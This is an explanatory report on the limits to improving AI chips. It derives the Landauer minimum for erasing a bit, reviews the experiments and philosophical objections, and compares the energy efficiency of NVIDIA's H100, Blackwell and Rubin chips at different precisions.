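# Physical limits and engineering limits on AI hardware

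## What is being limited, and by what kind of limit

AI hardware means the chips that train and run artificial-intelligence systems, and the memory and wiring that supply them with data. These chips have improved quickly, and many forecasts about AI assume that they will keep improving. The laws of nature set physical limits on that improvement. Engineering limits come from problems that those laws allow us to solve but that nobody has solved yet. Cost also limits improvement. How much improvement remains depends on which kind of limit one means and on what counts as improvement, since a chip can get faster without getting cheaper or using less energy per calculation.

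### What an AI chip does

Current AI models consist mostly of a very large collection of numbers called weights. To produce an output, the chip performs matrix multiplication, which means multiplying incoming numbers by the weights and adding up the products, billions of times over. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, the manual for Google's AI chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs), describes a grid of 128 by 128 small units. Each unit multiplies two numbers, adds the result to a running total and passes the total to the next unit. One grid completes 16,384 of these steps at every tick of the chip's clock. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the other common type of AI chip, do the same arithmetic with thousands of units that are more general-purpose.

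Chips also need time to fetch numbers from memory. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, works through an example in which a model with 200 billion weights is spread over 32 of Google's chips. Reading every weight from memory once takes about 10 milliseconds, so each step of text generation takes at least that long, however fast the multipliers are. Fetching also uses energy. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives typical figures of about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) for one arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers and about 5,000 femtojoules to fetch a single bit from main memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as using it once. Matrix multiplication makes this practical for AI chips because it uses each fetched number many times.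 Multiplying two n-by-n matrices involves 2n² numbers and about 2n³ operations, so each number is used in n multiplications.

Transistors perform the arithmetic. A transistor is an electrical switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows. Its two states represent the 0 and 1 of a bit, the smallest unit of information. A few transistors make a logic gate, such as one that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, and a few dozen gates make a multiplier. Ho and colleagues estimate that a multiplier for 4-bit whole numbers needs about 300 transistors. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 80 billion transistors.

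Nearly all current digital chips use one transistor technology, CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor). It is called "complementary" because each gate pairs two opposite types of transistor. When one conducts, the other blocks, so little current flows except while the gate is switching. Perkowitz's *The physics of novel computation* traces switching devices from electromechanical relays through vacuum tubes and single transistors to CMOS. A modern CMOS transistor needs femtojoules for each switching event, about a million times less than the nanojoules an older single transistor needed. Vacuum tubes had limits too, and computing got past them by moving to a different switching device.

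### Four meanings of "better"

The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation, so a multiply-and-add counts as two. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOPs per second (FLOP/s) when it works on 16-bit numbers.

Precision is the number of bits used to store each number. A 16-bit format such as FP16 has 65,536 possible bit patterns, while a 4-bit format such as FP4 has only 16, so it is very coarse. But 4-bit numbers take much less work to multiply. The schoolbook method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes 16 single-bit products for a pair of 4-bit numbers and 256 for a pair of 16-bit numbers. By this rule, the work grows with the square of the precision.

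Real chips follow the rule only loosely. According to How To Scale Your Model, Google's TPU v5e doubles its speed when it goes from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, while the older TPU v4 gains nothing. NVIDIA's specifications for its newer Rubin GPU work out to about 4 petaflops (4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) per chip in 16-bit formats and 50 petaflops in the company's own 4-bit format for inference (running a finished model). The same chip's advertised speed thus varies by a factor of more than twelve, so a FLOP figure is of little use unless the precision is given. Lower precision also saves memory and energy, but the computer architect Norm Jouppi cautioned in a 2025 talk that a smaller format must still match the accuracy of the larger one.

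"Better hardware" can mean more operations per joule of energy, per second, per chip or per dollar. Operations per joule, written FLOP/J, is the measure closest to physics. A watt is one joule per second, so FLOP/J is the same as FLOP/s per watt. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the H100 at up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J for 16-bit numbers.

A limit on one of these measures need not limit the others, and clock speed is the standard example. Through the 1990s, each generation of processors had a higher clock speed than the last, until in the early 2000s faster switching produced more heat than manufacturers could easily remove. Clock speeds have stayed at roughly 3 to 5 billion cycles per second since then, according to Perkowitz. But operations per second per chip kept rising because designers put many processing units side by side. This only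 helps with work that can be split into parallel pieces. Matrix multiplication can be split this way, which is much of the reason AI has been able to use the extra units.

The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only a certain area at a time, which limits the size of a single piece of silicon, or die. NVIDIA builds each Rubin GPU from two dies of the maximum size, joined inside one package by a fast link, giving it 336 billion transistors, more than four times as many as the H100. The chip that customers buy can therefore be larger than the limit on a single die. But the second die needs its own silicon and power, so joining dies raises operations per chip without, by itself, raising operations per joule.

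These measures improve at different rates. Epoch AI's 2023 analysis *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the speed of AI chips had been doubling every 2.3 years, their speed per dollar every 2.1 years and their speed per watt every 3.0 years. Over a decade, those rates compound to factors of about 20, 27 and 10. A twenty-fold increase in speed with a ten-fold increase in efficiency implies that chips draw about twice the power. Speed per dollar also depends on pricing, so a manufacturer can improve it by cutting its profit margin, without changing the chip. For the AI chips that customers bought between early 2023 and the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew about 49% a year, measured in bit-operations, a unit that accounts for the precision of each operation.

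In this report, "room" means the ratio of what a stated limit allows to what current hardware achieves, on the same measure. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS chips could reach about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J at 16-bit precision. Dividing by the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² gives room of about 200, a little over two orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). The estimate is rough, and Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000.

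People most easily forget the "on the same measure" part of the definition. The same paper also estimates a limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J for 4-bit numbers. Dividing that by the H100's 16-bit figure would give room of more than 3,000, which is 16 times too large because the number formats differ.

### Four kinds of limit

A limit set by physical law holds for every possible device under its stated conditions. London and Sydney lie about 17,000 kilometres apart along the Earth's surface, and light needs about 57 milliseconds to cover that distance, so no cable along that route can carry a voice any faster. The same law applies inside a computer. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of the H100's clock. For energy, the most important limit of this kind is the Landauer limit, the least heat released when one bit is erased. It applies only to erasure, so a computation that erased nothing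 would fall outside it.

A mechanism limit also follows from physics, but it applies to only one way of doing a job. An incandescent bulb makes light by heating a wire filament, and at any temperature a filament can survive, most of the energy leaves as invisible infrared. LEDs produce light by a different process, so this limit does not apply to them. The CMOS ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculate is a mechanism limit because it assumes that transistors lose most of their stored energy as heat whenever they switch. Their calculation explicitly excludes designs that recover this energy, known as adiabatic or reversible designs.

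An engineering limit is a barrier that no law of nature imposes but that nobody has yet overcome in a working product. The lack of a vaccine against the common cold is an example. In computing, Perkowitz describes magnetic memories that perform logic where the data are stored, which would remove much of the traffic between memory and processor. Laboratories have shown that the idea works on a small scale, but noise and large-scale manufacture remain unsolved problems.

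An economic limit is the point past which an improvement is possible but not worth its cost. A fourth pane of glass in a living-room window would save some heat, but in most climates the savings would never cover the price of the glass. Chips reach this limit early because they are so expensive to design. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) observed that the cost of designing an advanced chip had become prohibitive for products with a small market. Existing investment in CMOS also discourages a switch to a rival technology, which has to be good enough to justify replacing factories and design tools as well as chips.

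Markov adopts an older engineering scheme that sorts limits by where they occur in the machine, using five levels (fundamental, material, device, circuit and system). This is more useful to a designer than to someone who wants to know whether a limit will last. For example, the "fundamental" row of Markov's table contains both the speed of light and the diffraction limit on how finely a lens can focus.

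In the terms used here, the diffraction limit on chipmaking was a mechanism limit, though it must have looked like a law for a long time. Chipmakers got round it years ago, whereas nobody has got round the speed of light. They print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask. By the textbook formula, laser light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres should not produce features much smaller than 69 nanometres, but manufacturers used it for the generations of chips labelled 45 to 22 nanometres, and later for 14. They lit the mask asymmetrically and shifted the edges of its pattern so that the blurred image came out in the shape they wanted. Light diffracted as before, but the formula was based on the assumption that the mask looks like the picture it prints, and engineers dropped that assumption.

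### The dispute

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundred-fold within the current paradigm and about a million-fold if it approached the Landauer limit. It adds that reversible computing might go further. By contrast, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018, have since gained only from one-off features, and "will no longer improve meaningfully".

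Forethought and Dettmers both appeal to physics, but Forethought measures operations per joule and Dettmers measures performance per cost, so evidence for one claim does not automatically count against the other. The claims also cover different time frames, so a distant physical limit is compatible with a long stall before hardware reaches it.

Deciding how much of each claim is right starts with calculating the least energy that physical law allows for a computation and comparing a real chip with that minimum. Physics also limits speed, storage and distance, and these bounds need checking too because a chip might reach one of them before it reaches the energy limit. The next step is to sort the barriers that fill the gap into the four kinds, and to ask which of them could be avoided by reversible computing or by hardware that works with light, analog signals, thermal noise or superconductors.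 Judging either side's arguments fairly then requires an estimate of the remaining gap in years and money.

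## Calculate the least energy a bit can cost

The Landauer limit is named after Rolf Landauer, an IBM physicist who argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release heat. Erasing a bit means resetting it to a standard value, usually 0, whatever it held before. His claim, known as Landauer's principle, follows from the second law of thermodynamics.

### From two possible states to one

We can model a one-bit memory as a particle in a trap with two wells and a barrier between them. The particle represents 0 in the left well and 1 in the right well. A substance that can absorb heat, such as air or water, surrounds the trap at temperature T.

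Entropy measures how many states a system might be in. For W equally likely states, it equals k ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Before the erasure, the particle is equally likely to be in either well, so W is 2 and the memory's entropy is k ln 2. After it, the particle is certainly in the left well, so W is 1 and the entropy is zero.

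By the second law, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. When surroundings at temperature T absorb an amount of heat Q, their entropy rises by Q/T. Q/T must therefore be at least k ln 2, and multiplying both sides by T gives the limit:

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules and ln 2 is 0.693, so the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. Erasing a terabyte of data, or 8 × 10¹² bits, must therefore release at least about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules. The derivation doesn't depend on what the memory is made of or how it works, so a better transistor cannot lower the limit.

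This minimum applies only to erasure, which here means any operation that loses information. A NOT gate has no such minimum, because its input can be worked out from its output. An AND gate does lose information, because three of its four possible input pairs give the output 0. If the inputs are random and the computer then discards them, two bits of information go in and about 0.81 bits come out. The gate loses about 1.19 bits, so the minimum energy is about 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that kept enough information to undo each step could avoid most of these losses, which is the idea behind reversible computing.

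The derivation also assumes that the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A memory that nearly always holds 0 has less entropy to lose. Only an infinitely slow erasure reaches the limit, because the particle has to stay in thermal balance with its surroundings at every moment. In that ideal case the total entropy does not rise, because the surroundings gain the k ln 2 that the memory loses, and running the process backwards would return it.

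### What the experiments measured

Nobody tested the principle for fifty years, because the heat involved is far too small for any thermometer. Tests became possible only once physicists had a method of calculating the heat from a particle's recorded path and the forces on it. Antoine Bérut and colleagues published the first test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full.

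Their memory was a silica bead, two micrometres across, in water. A laser beam held the bead by jumping between two spots about a micrometre apart, 10,000 times a second, so fast that the spots acted as two permanent wells. At high laser power the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT high, and the bead crossed it by chance only about once in 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser until the barrier was about 2.2 kT high, then moved the water cell so that the water dragged the bead towards the well that stood for 0. They then stopped the drag and raised the barrier again. They used the same procedure whichever well the bead started in, and repeated it a few hundred times at each setting.

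Slower erasures released less heat. Bérut and colleagues fitted the average heat with a constant plus a term inversely proportional to the duration of the erasure. The constant was 0.72 kT, compared with a predicted 0.693 kT.

The test's weakness was that the erasure sometimes failed. While the barrier was low, the bead could slip back, so at most about 95% of runs ended with the bead in the correct well. A partial erasure has a lower minimum heat. If the bit ends up correct with probability p, the limit is kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], which falls to 0.49 kT at p = 0.95 and to zero at p = 0.5, where nothing has been erased. To estimate the heat from a perfect erasure, the group averaged only the runs in which the bead was in the correct well when the drag stopped. This is a reasonable approximation when failures are rare, but it is still a correction to the raw data.

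In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer measured the work needed to erase one bit. They photographed a fluorescent particle, 200 nanometres across, every 10 milliseconds and applied a voltage that pushed it as a double well would have at that position. Because the wells existed only in the control software, they could have any shape, and the experimenters chose a barrier of 13 kT, high enough to prevent accidental crossings. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier, tilted the wells to one side, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. Extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, the work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

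They also ran a control, which is more persuasive than the extra precision. They repeated the cycle without the tilt, so the particle ended in either well with equal probability. The barrier went down and up as before, but the number of possible states stayed at two. This cycle took 0.05 kT of work, again with an uncertainty of 0.03. Nearly all the work in the main experiment therefore went into turning two states into one, as Landauer had argued, and very little into moving the barrier.

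Individual runs in both experiments often used less energy than the limit, and some even took heat out of the water, because random collisions with water molecules pushed the particle the right way. The law restricts only the average, so these runs do not break it.

*Feedback traps for virtual potentials* (2016) reports a later version of the trap experiment that measured both the work put in and the heat given off. Other tests used different kinds of memory. In 2016 Hong and colleagues measured about 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules for nanomagnetic bits, about 44% above the limit, in a device much closer to real computer storage than a bead in water. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a 2018 experiment by Yan and colleagues that confirmed the principle with a single atom.

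Two results look like exceptions to this limit. According to the review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), erasing a memory with two unequal wells can take less energy than kT ln 2. This is probably because a particle has more possible positions in a wide well than in a narrow one, so a particle sent to the wide well loses less entropy overall. *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026) describes erasures that used only 78% of the limit. The memory depended on a feedback circuit, and a deliberate delay in the circuit's switching effectively cooled the memory. Without the delay, the energy required returned to the normal limit. Neither result lets computer designers save energy overall, since a machine has to reset its unequal memories again and power its own feedback circuits.

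The same caution applies to the successful tests, because their published figures count only the energy exchanged with the particle and leave out the laser, the camera and the computer. A 15-milliwatt beam running for 40 seconds, about as long as the slowest bead erasures took, delivers 0.6 joules, or about 2 × 10²⁰ times the Landauer limit. So the experiments confirm the minimum, but nobody has built a complete machine that comes close to it.

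### The objections

Charles Bennett, the physicist who worked out the theory of reversible computing, reviewed criticisms of Landauer's principle in *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon* (2003). He gave most credit to one by the philosophers John Earman and John Norton, which concerns Maxwell's demon. The demon is an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, creating a temperature difference without doing work, in breach of the second law. Bennett had argued that the demon must eventually erase its memory of the molecules, and that the heat from the erasure keeps the second law from being broken. Earman and Norton replied that if Landauer's principle itself rests on the second law, nobody can use it to defend that law. Their objection may be right about the demon, but it doesn't weaken the limit on hardware, because a limit that follows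 from the second law is as secure as the law itself.

Other critics say the principle is false because a machine could in theory lose information without raising the entropy of its surroundings. Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, shows when this could be true. He imagines a box containing one gas molecule, which represents 0 in the left half and 1 in the right half. Turning the box ninety degrees removes the left-right difference without using energy, but the molecule's new position, in the top or bottom half, still records the old bit. Norton calls this weak erasure, because a trace of the old bit survives in the surroundings, and he finds no minimum energy for it. Strong erasure leaves the surroundings in the same state whatever the bit was, and Norton himself derives a minimum of kT ln 2 for it. Weak erasure is of limited use to a computer, which would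 eventually run out of places to put its old data.

Norton still rejects the usual derivation. He argues that a stored bit is definitely 0 or definitely 1, so uncertainty about which it is should not count as thermodynamic entropy. His own derivation compares the volumes of physical states open to the system, and it gives the same figure for a bit with two equal states. For bits that are usually 0, the standard theory allows erasure with less energy, whereas Norton thinks that strong erasure takes the full kT ln 2 every time.

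Norton's more serious objection is that the Landauer limit is far too low. At the scale of single molecules, every process can run backwards by chance. The odds that it has finished, rather than slipped back, are e^(ΔS/k) to 1, where ΔS is the entropy it has created. A process that creates only k ln 2 has odds of 2 to 1, which is far too unreliable for a computer. Odds of 20 to 1 require 3k, more than four times as much. Norton concludes that nothing could reach or even approach the limit.

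The philosopher Wayne Myrvold had already answered an earlier version of this argument in *Shakin' All Over* (2020), which proves the limit while accounting for random fluctuations. If one procedure sends two distinguishable states to the same final state, with entropy increases of δ₁ and δ₂, then e^(−δ₁/k) + e^(−δ₂/k) cannot exceed 1. Erasing one state can therefore add little entropy only if erasing the other adds a lot. If erasing a 0 adds 0.1k, erasing a 1 must add at least 2.35k, and the average of the two can never be less than k ln 2. Myrvold also argues that fluctuations make the heat vary from run to run without raising its average, so a slow enough process can come arbitrarily close to the limit.

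The two philosophers draw the boundary of the system in different places. Myrvold treats the fields and walls that steer the particle as outside controls and does not count the energy needed to operate them. Norton includes everything in one closed system that has to run by itself. The trap experiments fit Myrvold's account, since Jun and colleagues erased bits reliably for 0.71 kT each, but their measurements left out the energy used by the controls, and Norton would look for the missing entropy there. Both philosophers accept kT ln 2 as a minimum, but they disagree about how far above it a complete machine must stay.

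### The price of speed

The laboratory erasures that came close to the limit took from a few hundred milliseconds to hundreds of seconds, according to *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022). A chip's clock ticks a billion times a second or more. Faster erasure costs more, for the same reason that dragging a spoon quickly through honey takes more work than dragging it slowly. For an erasure that lasts a time τ, the minimum heat is roughly

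kT ln 2 + C/τ

where C depends on the device. For the bead in water, C was about 8 kT-seconds, so a ten-second erasure released about 0.8 kT on top of the limit and a five-second erasure about 1.6 kT.

That value of C applies to a large bead in a viscous liquid. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the least extra energy any procedure could use and found it proportional to the variance of the particle's position. With the same friction, a memory one-tenth as wide would therefore need one-hundredth of the extra energy at the same speed. In 2018 Gaudenzi and colleagues erased bits held in molecular magnets at 1 kelvin. The magnets responded so quickly that the erasure was both fast and close to the limit.

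Erasing a bit may also take a minimum amount of time. In *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022) analysed a bit stored as the presence or absence of a single particle. Their results suggest a minimum of about ħ/kT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, or 25 femtoseconds at room temperature. One tick of a 1-gigahertz clock lasts about 40,000 times as long. Speed alone therefore does not seem to prevent a suitable device from erasing a bit in a nanosecond with little more energy than the Landauer limit.

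Today's memory chips are not such devices. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements of real memory cells in which slower operations released more heat, in proportion to their duration. The likely reason is leakage, since some current flows through a powered cell even when it is idle. Slowing down reduces friction but lets more current leak, so the speed that uses the least energy is neither the fastest nor the slowest.

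Speed is only one of several constraints that raise the energy a computation needs. In *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024) call the Landauer limit "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers". They accept the limit itself but object that it assumes a free choice among all physical processes, whereas real computers must finish on time, repeat the same process at every tick of the clock and consist of separate parts. Physicists have only recently learned to calculate how much energy each restriction adds in systems far from thermal equilibrium, using stochastic thermodynamics.

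Their general bound on speed depends on the average number of random jumps a system makes between states during the operation. Completely erasing a random bit takes at least kT/(2A) of extra energy, where A is that average. The extra energy is at least 0.05 kT if the memory jumps ten times on average before it settles, and at least 0.5 kT if it has time for only one jump.

An eraser also wastes energy when the bits it receives have different statistics from those it was designed for. Suppose an eraser is as efficient as possible for random bits, but the bits it receives are 0 nine times out of ten. By the standard theory, the best possible eraser for such bits would release 0.33 kT of heat on average, but this one still releases 0.69 kT. A clocked computer cannot avoid this waste, because it repeats one fixed physical process while the statistics of its data change from step to step.

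Processing related data in separate parts wastes energy in a similar way. Two memory cells that always hold the same value contain only one bit of information between them, so erasing them jointly could release as little as kT ln 2 of heat. Two circuits that each erase one cell, with no access to the other, must release at least twice that. A chip has billions of gates that process related data separately like this.

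The extra energy in these examples is small, at a fraction of kT or a few kT per operation. Reliability requires far more energy.

### The price of reliability

Thermal motion occasionally gives a particle enough energy to cross the barrier, which flips the bit. The chance of this falls exponentially as the barrier rises, roughly as e^(−E/kT) for a barrier of energy E. In the bead experiment, raising the barrier from about 2.2 kT to about 8 kT lengthened the average wait between crossings from 10 seconds to 3,000 seconds, a factor of 300. The formula gives a factor of about 330, but the match is partly luck because the shape of the wells also changed.

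Now take a chip with 10¹¹ switching devices, slightly more than the H100 has, and let each device switch a billion times a second. A year has 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the chip makes about 3.2 × 10²⁷ switches a year. If its owner will accept one thermal error in that time, the chance of an error at each switch must be one in 3.2 × 10²⁷. Setting e^(−E/kT) equal to that chance gives

E = kT ln(3.2 × 10²⁷) ≈ 63 kT

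At room temperature this is 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per switch, about 90 times the Landauer limit.

The calculation is crude because it assumes that every device switches at every tick and that each switching event has exactly one chance to fail. But the logarithm makes the answer insensitive to these assumptions. Ten times as many devices would add only 2.3 kT, and accepting an error every second instead of every year would lower the requirement to 46 kT. Even an error rate of one per million switching events would require 14 kT, which is 20 times the Landauer limit.

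A device needs this much energy to hold its state securely, but it may not have to turn all of it into heat. In the trap experiment, the barrier was 13 kT high, but the particle gave off only 0.71 kT because the experimenters raised and lowered the barrier slowly. Ordinary CMOS circuits do discard their stored energy, so 63 kT is their minimum at this level of reliability, which makes it a mechanism limit. Under Norton's formula, odds of 3.2 × 10²⁷ to 1 require an entropy of 63k in any device, so he and Myrvold differ by a factor of about 90 on the energy an ideal computer would need to be this reliable.

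Precision also requires dissipating energy. For systems in a steady state, Wolpert and colleagues give a rule that links the steadiness of any current to the entropy the system creates. To keep random variation within 1% of the average current, the system must create at least 20,000k of entropy over the period in question. This minimum applies to a whole signal rather than a single bit, so it isn't directly comparable to the 63 kT figure, but it helps explain why sharp, clean digital signals take so much more energy than the Landauer limit.

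In 2014, Jun and colleagues put the lowest switching energies in chips at about 1,000 kT, which was still above the reliability minimum.

### Why cooling does not lower the bill

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so cooling a chip lowers the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. In liquid nitrogen, at 77 kelvin, the minimum is 0.74 × 10⁻²¹ joules, about a quarter of the room-temperature figure. But heat does not flow by itself from a cold chip to a warm room, so a refrigerator has to pump it there, and the power this takes offsets the saving.

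The second law also sets the least power that a refrigerator can use. Removing heat Q from a chip at temperature T takes away entropy Q/T. The refrigerator must deliver at least that much entropy to the room, which is at a higher temperature T₀, and this means delivering heat of at least Q × T₀/T. The difference between the heat delivered and the heat removed is the work that someone has to supply:

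work = Q × (T₀/T − 1)

This is the Carnot formula for an ideal refrigerator. The total energy bill is the chip's own heat plus this work, which comes to Q × T₀/T. For a chip that erases at the Landauer limit, Q is kT ln 2. Putting that into the total gives

kT ln 2 × T₀/T = kT₀ ln 2

The chip's temperature cancels out, so the total energy depends only on the temperature of the room. At liquid nitrogen temperature, erasing a bit takes 0.74 × 10⁻²¹ joules and the ideal refrigerator uses 2.13 × 10⁻²¹, for a total of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹, the same as at room temperature. Real refrigerators fall well short of the ideal, so in practice the cold chip takes more energy. The 63 kT needed for reliability is also proportional to temperature, so the chip's temperature cancels there too.

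Running the chip hot doesn't save energy either. The minimum energy to erase a bit is 20% higher at 360 kelvin than at 300. *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation* (Potapov, 2026) applies the Carnot formula for engines to computer hardware. By that formula, a perfect heat engine could recover a fraction 1 − T₀/T of the heat as useful work, where T is the chip's temperature and T₀ is that of its surroundings. With the chip at 360 kelvin and the surroundings at 300, the engine could recover one-sixth of the heat, which brings the net energy back to exactly kT₀ ln 2.

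In a naturally cold place, a computer can stay cold without using energy to pump heat away. At 230 kelvin, an outdoor temperature found in Antarctica, the limit is about 23% lower than in a warm room. Deep space is colder still, but a computer there can lose heat only by radiation, and a surface at 77 kelvin radiates about 1/230 as much heat as the same surface at 300 kelvin.

Cooling can still be worthwhile for other reasons. It may reduce leakage or allow a lower voltage, and some devices work only when cold. But removing all the chip's heat raises total energy use to at least T₀/T times what the chip uses alone, so cooling saves energy overall only if it cuts the chip's own use by more than that factor. With a perfect refrigerator, the factor is about 4 at 77 kelvin and 75 at 4 kelvin, a typical working temperature for superconducting circuits.

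## Measure a current AI chip against that minimum

The Landauer limit is a minimum energy per erased bit, but chipmakers rate their products in operations per second. Comparing the two requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. No single number is correct, because the number of bits a floating-point operation erases depends on what happens to its inputs afterwards and on how the circuit does the arithmetic.

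### How many bits an operation erases

The simplest method counts only input and output bits. An 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases eight bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds the total to 10. Erasing ten bits releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at room temperature, so a machine that erased ten bits per FLOP could do at most about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J.

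This count assumes that the computer discards its inputs, which no physical law requires. The basic step in matrix multiplication multiplies an input a by a weight b and adds the product to a running total s. If the computer keeps a and b when it replaces s with s + ab, subtracting ab from the new total recovers the old one. The step therefore loses no information, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for it.

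The argument fails if the computer rounds the total, as floating-point hardware usually does, because many different exact totals round to the same stored number. Rounding is easy to avoid with whole numbers. The product of two 8-bit numbers fits into 16 bits and the sum of 4,096 such products fits into 28, so a 32-bit running total stays exact.

A computer that keeps its inputs must eventually erase them to reuse the memory, but this adds very few erasures per FLOP. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, and the matrices contain 5.4 × 10⁸ bits, so erasing both at the end means erasing one bit for every 256 FLOPs. The minimum of ten erasures per FLOP therefore applies only to a machine that discards its inputs after every operation. Physical law would allow a machine that keeps them to erase far fewer bits.

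Existing circuits are far from either figure because they build each multiplication from many small gates. Ho and colleagues count transistor switches instead of erasures, since a CMOS transistor discards its stored energy whenever it switches, whether or not any information is lost. They start with a 4-bit multiplier made of 16 AND gates and 12 small adding circuits. This design needs 368 transistors, but they round their estimate down to 300 because designers can usually trim a circuit that they lay out as a whole. Typically only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at each tick of the clock, which gives a minimum of 30 switches per 4-bit FLOP. For their maximum of 3,000, they allow for ten times the 300 transistors, to control the calculation, and assume that all of them switch.

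The number of erasures assumed per FLOP can change the answer by several orders of magnitude. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, on the forum LessWrong, assumes about a million in one calculation but says a FLOP may not need that many. Using a million instead of ten would make a chip appear five orders of magnitude closer to the limit.

### FLOP per joule, from the makers' specifications

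To calculate a chip's FLOP/J, we can divide its peak speed by its maximum rated power. NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100 with a 16-bit speed of 1,979 teraflops (a teraflop is 10¹² FLOP/s) and a power of up to 700 watts. In a footnote, NVIDIA specifies that this speed requires "sparse" matrices, which contain many zeros, and that the speed is half as high for ordinary, "dense" ones. With dense matrices, the H100 therefore achieves 989.5 × 10¹² divided by 700, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J.

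Blackwell, the generation after the H100, comes in several versions. NVIDIA (2026) lists the B200 version at 2.25 petaflops of dense 16-bit compute and up to 1,000 watts, and the GB200 version at 2.5 petaflops and up to 1,200 watts, which makes the faster version slightly less efficient.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is harder to assess because its power rating is uncertain. In its June 2026 datasheet, NVIDIA gives dense speeds of 4 petaflops at 16 bits, 17.5 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. The datasheet has no power rating for the chip, but in the notes to its performance charts NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in one configuration. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the final rating at 2,300 watts. The table below shows both power figures.

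| Chip | Power (watts) | 16-bit (10¹² FLOP/J) | 8-bit (10¹² FLOP/J) | 4-bit (10¹² FLOP/J) | Distance from the ten-erasure minimum, at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 1.4 | 2.8 | no 4-bit format | 12 million |
| Blackwell B200 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 8 million |
| Blackwell GB200 | 1,200 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 8 million |
| Rubin at 1,800 W | 1,800 | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19 | 3.6 million |
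| Rubin at 2,300 W | 2,300 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15 | 4.6 million |

Current chips thus use several million times the minimum energy for a machine that erases ten bits per operation. Newer chips are closer to the minimum, but nearly all the recent progress has come at low precision. At 16 bits, Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 but draws 2.6 to 3.3 times as much power, so it is only about 1.2 to 1.5 times as efficient.

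A chip update can raise efficiency at one precision and lower it at another. For Blackwell Ultra, an updated version of Blackwell, NVIDIA raised the dense 4-bit speed from 10 to 15 petaflops. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GB300 GPU*, the 8-bit speed stayed at 5 petaflops while maximum power rose from 1,200 to 1,400 watts. Efficiency therefore rose by 29% at 4 bits and fell by 14% at 8 bits.

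### Comparisons that go wrong

NVIDIA's Rubin is at most 1.6 times as energy-efficient as the H100 when both chips are measured at 16 bits with dense figures. NVIDIA advertises Rubin at 50 petaflops for 4-bit inference, and dividing that by 1,800 watts suggests a twenty-fold improvement. That larger figure compares Rubin's sparse 4-bit speed with the H100's dense 16-bit speed.

On the H100 and Blackwell, the sparse speed applies when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip skips the multiplications by zero but NVIDIA still counts them, so the chip does only half the arithmetic counted in the sparse speed. Skipping them does save work for a model trained to have zeros in the right places.

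Published comparisons often mix sparse and dense figures. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* shows 16-bit speed rising from 2.25 petaflops in Blackwell to 5 in Blackwell Ultra. The first number matches Blackwell's dense speed and the second its sparse speed, so the apparent doubling probably comes from mixing the two. NVIDIA also mixes them. According to the small print in its Rubin datasheet, a chart showing a ten-fold gain in output per megawatt compares Rubin running sparse 4-bit arithmetic with Blackwell running dense.

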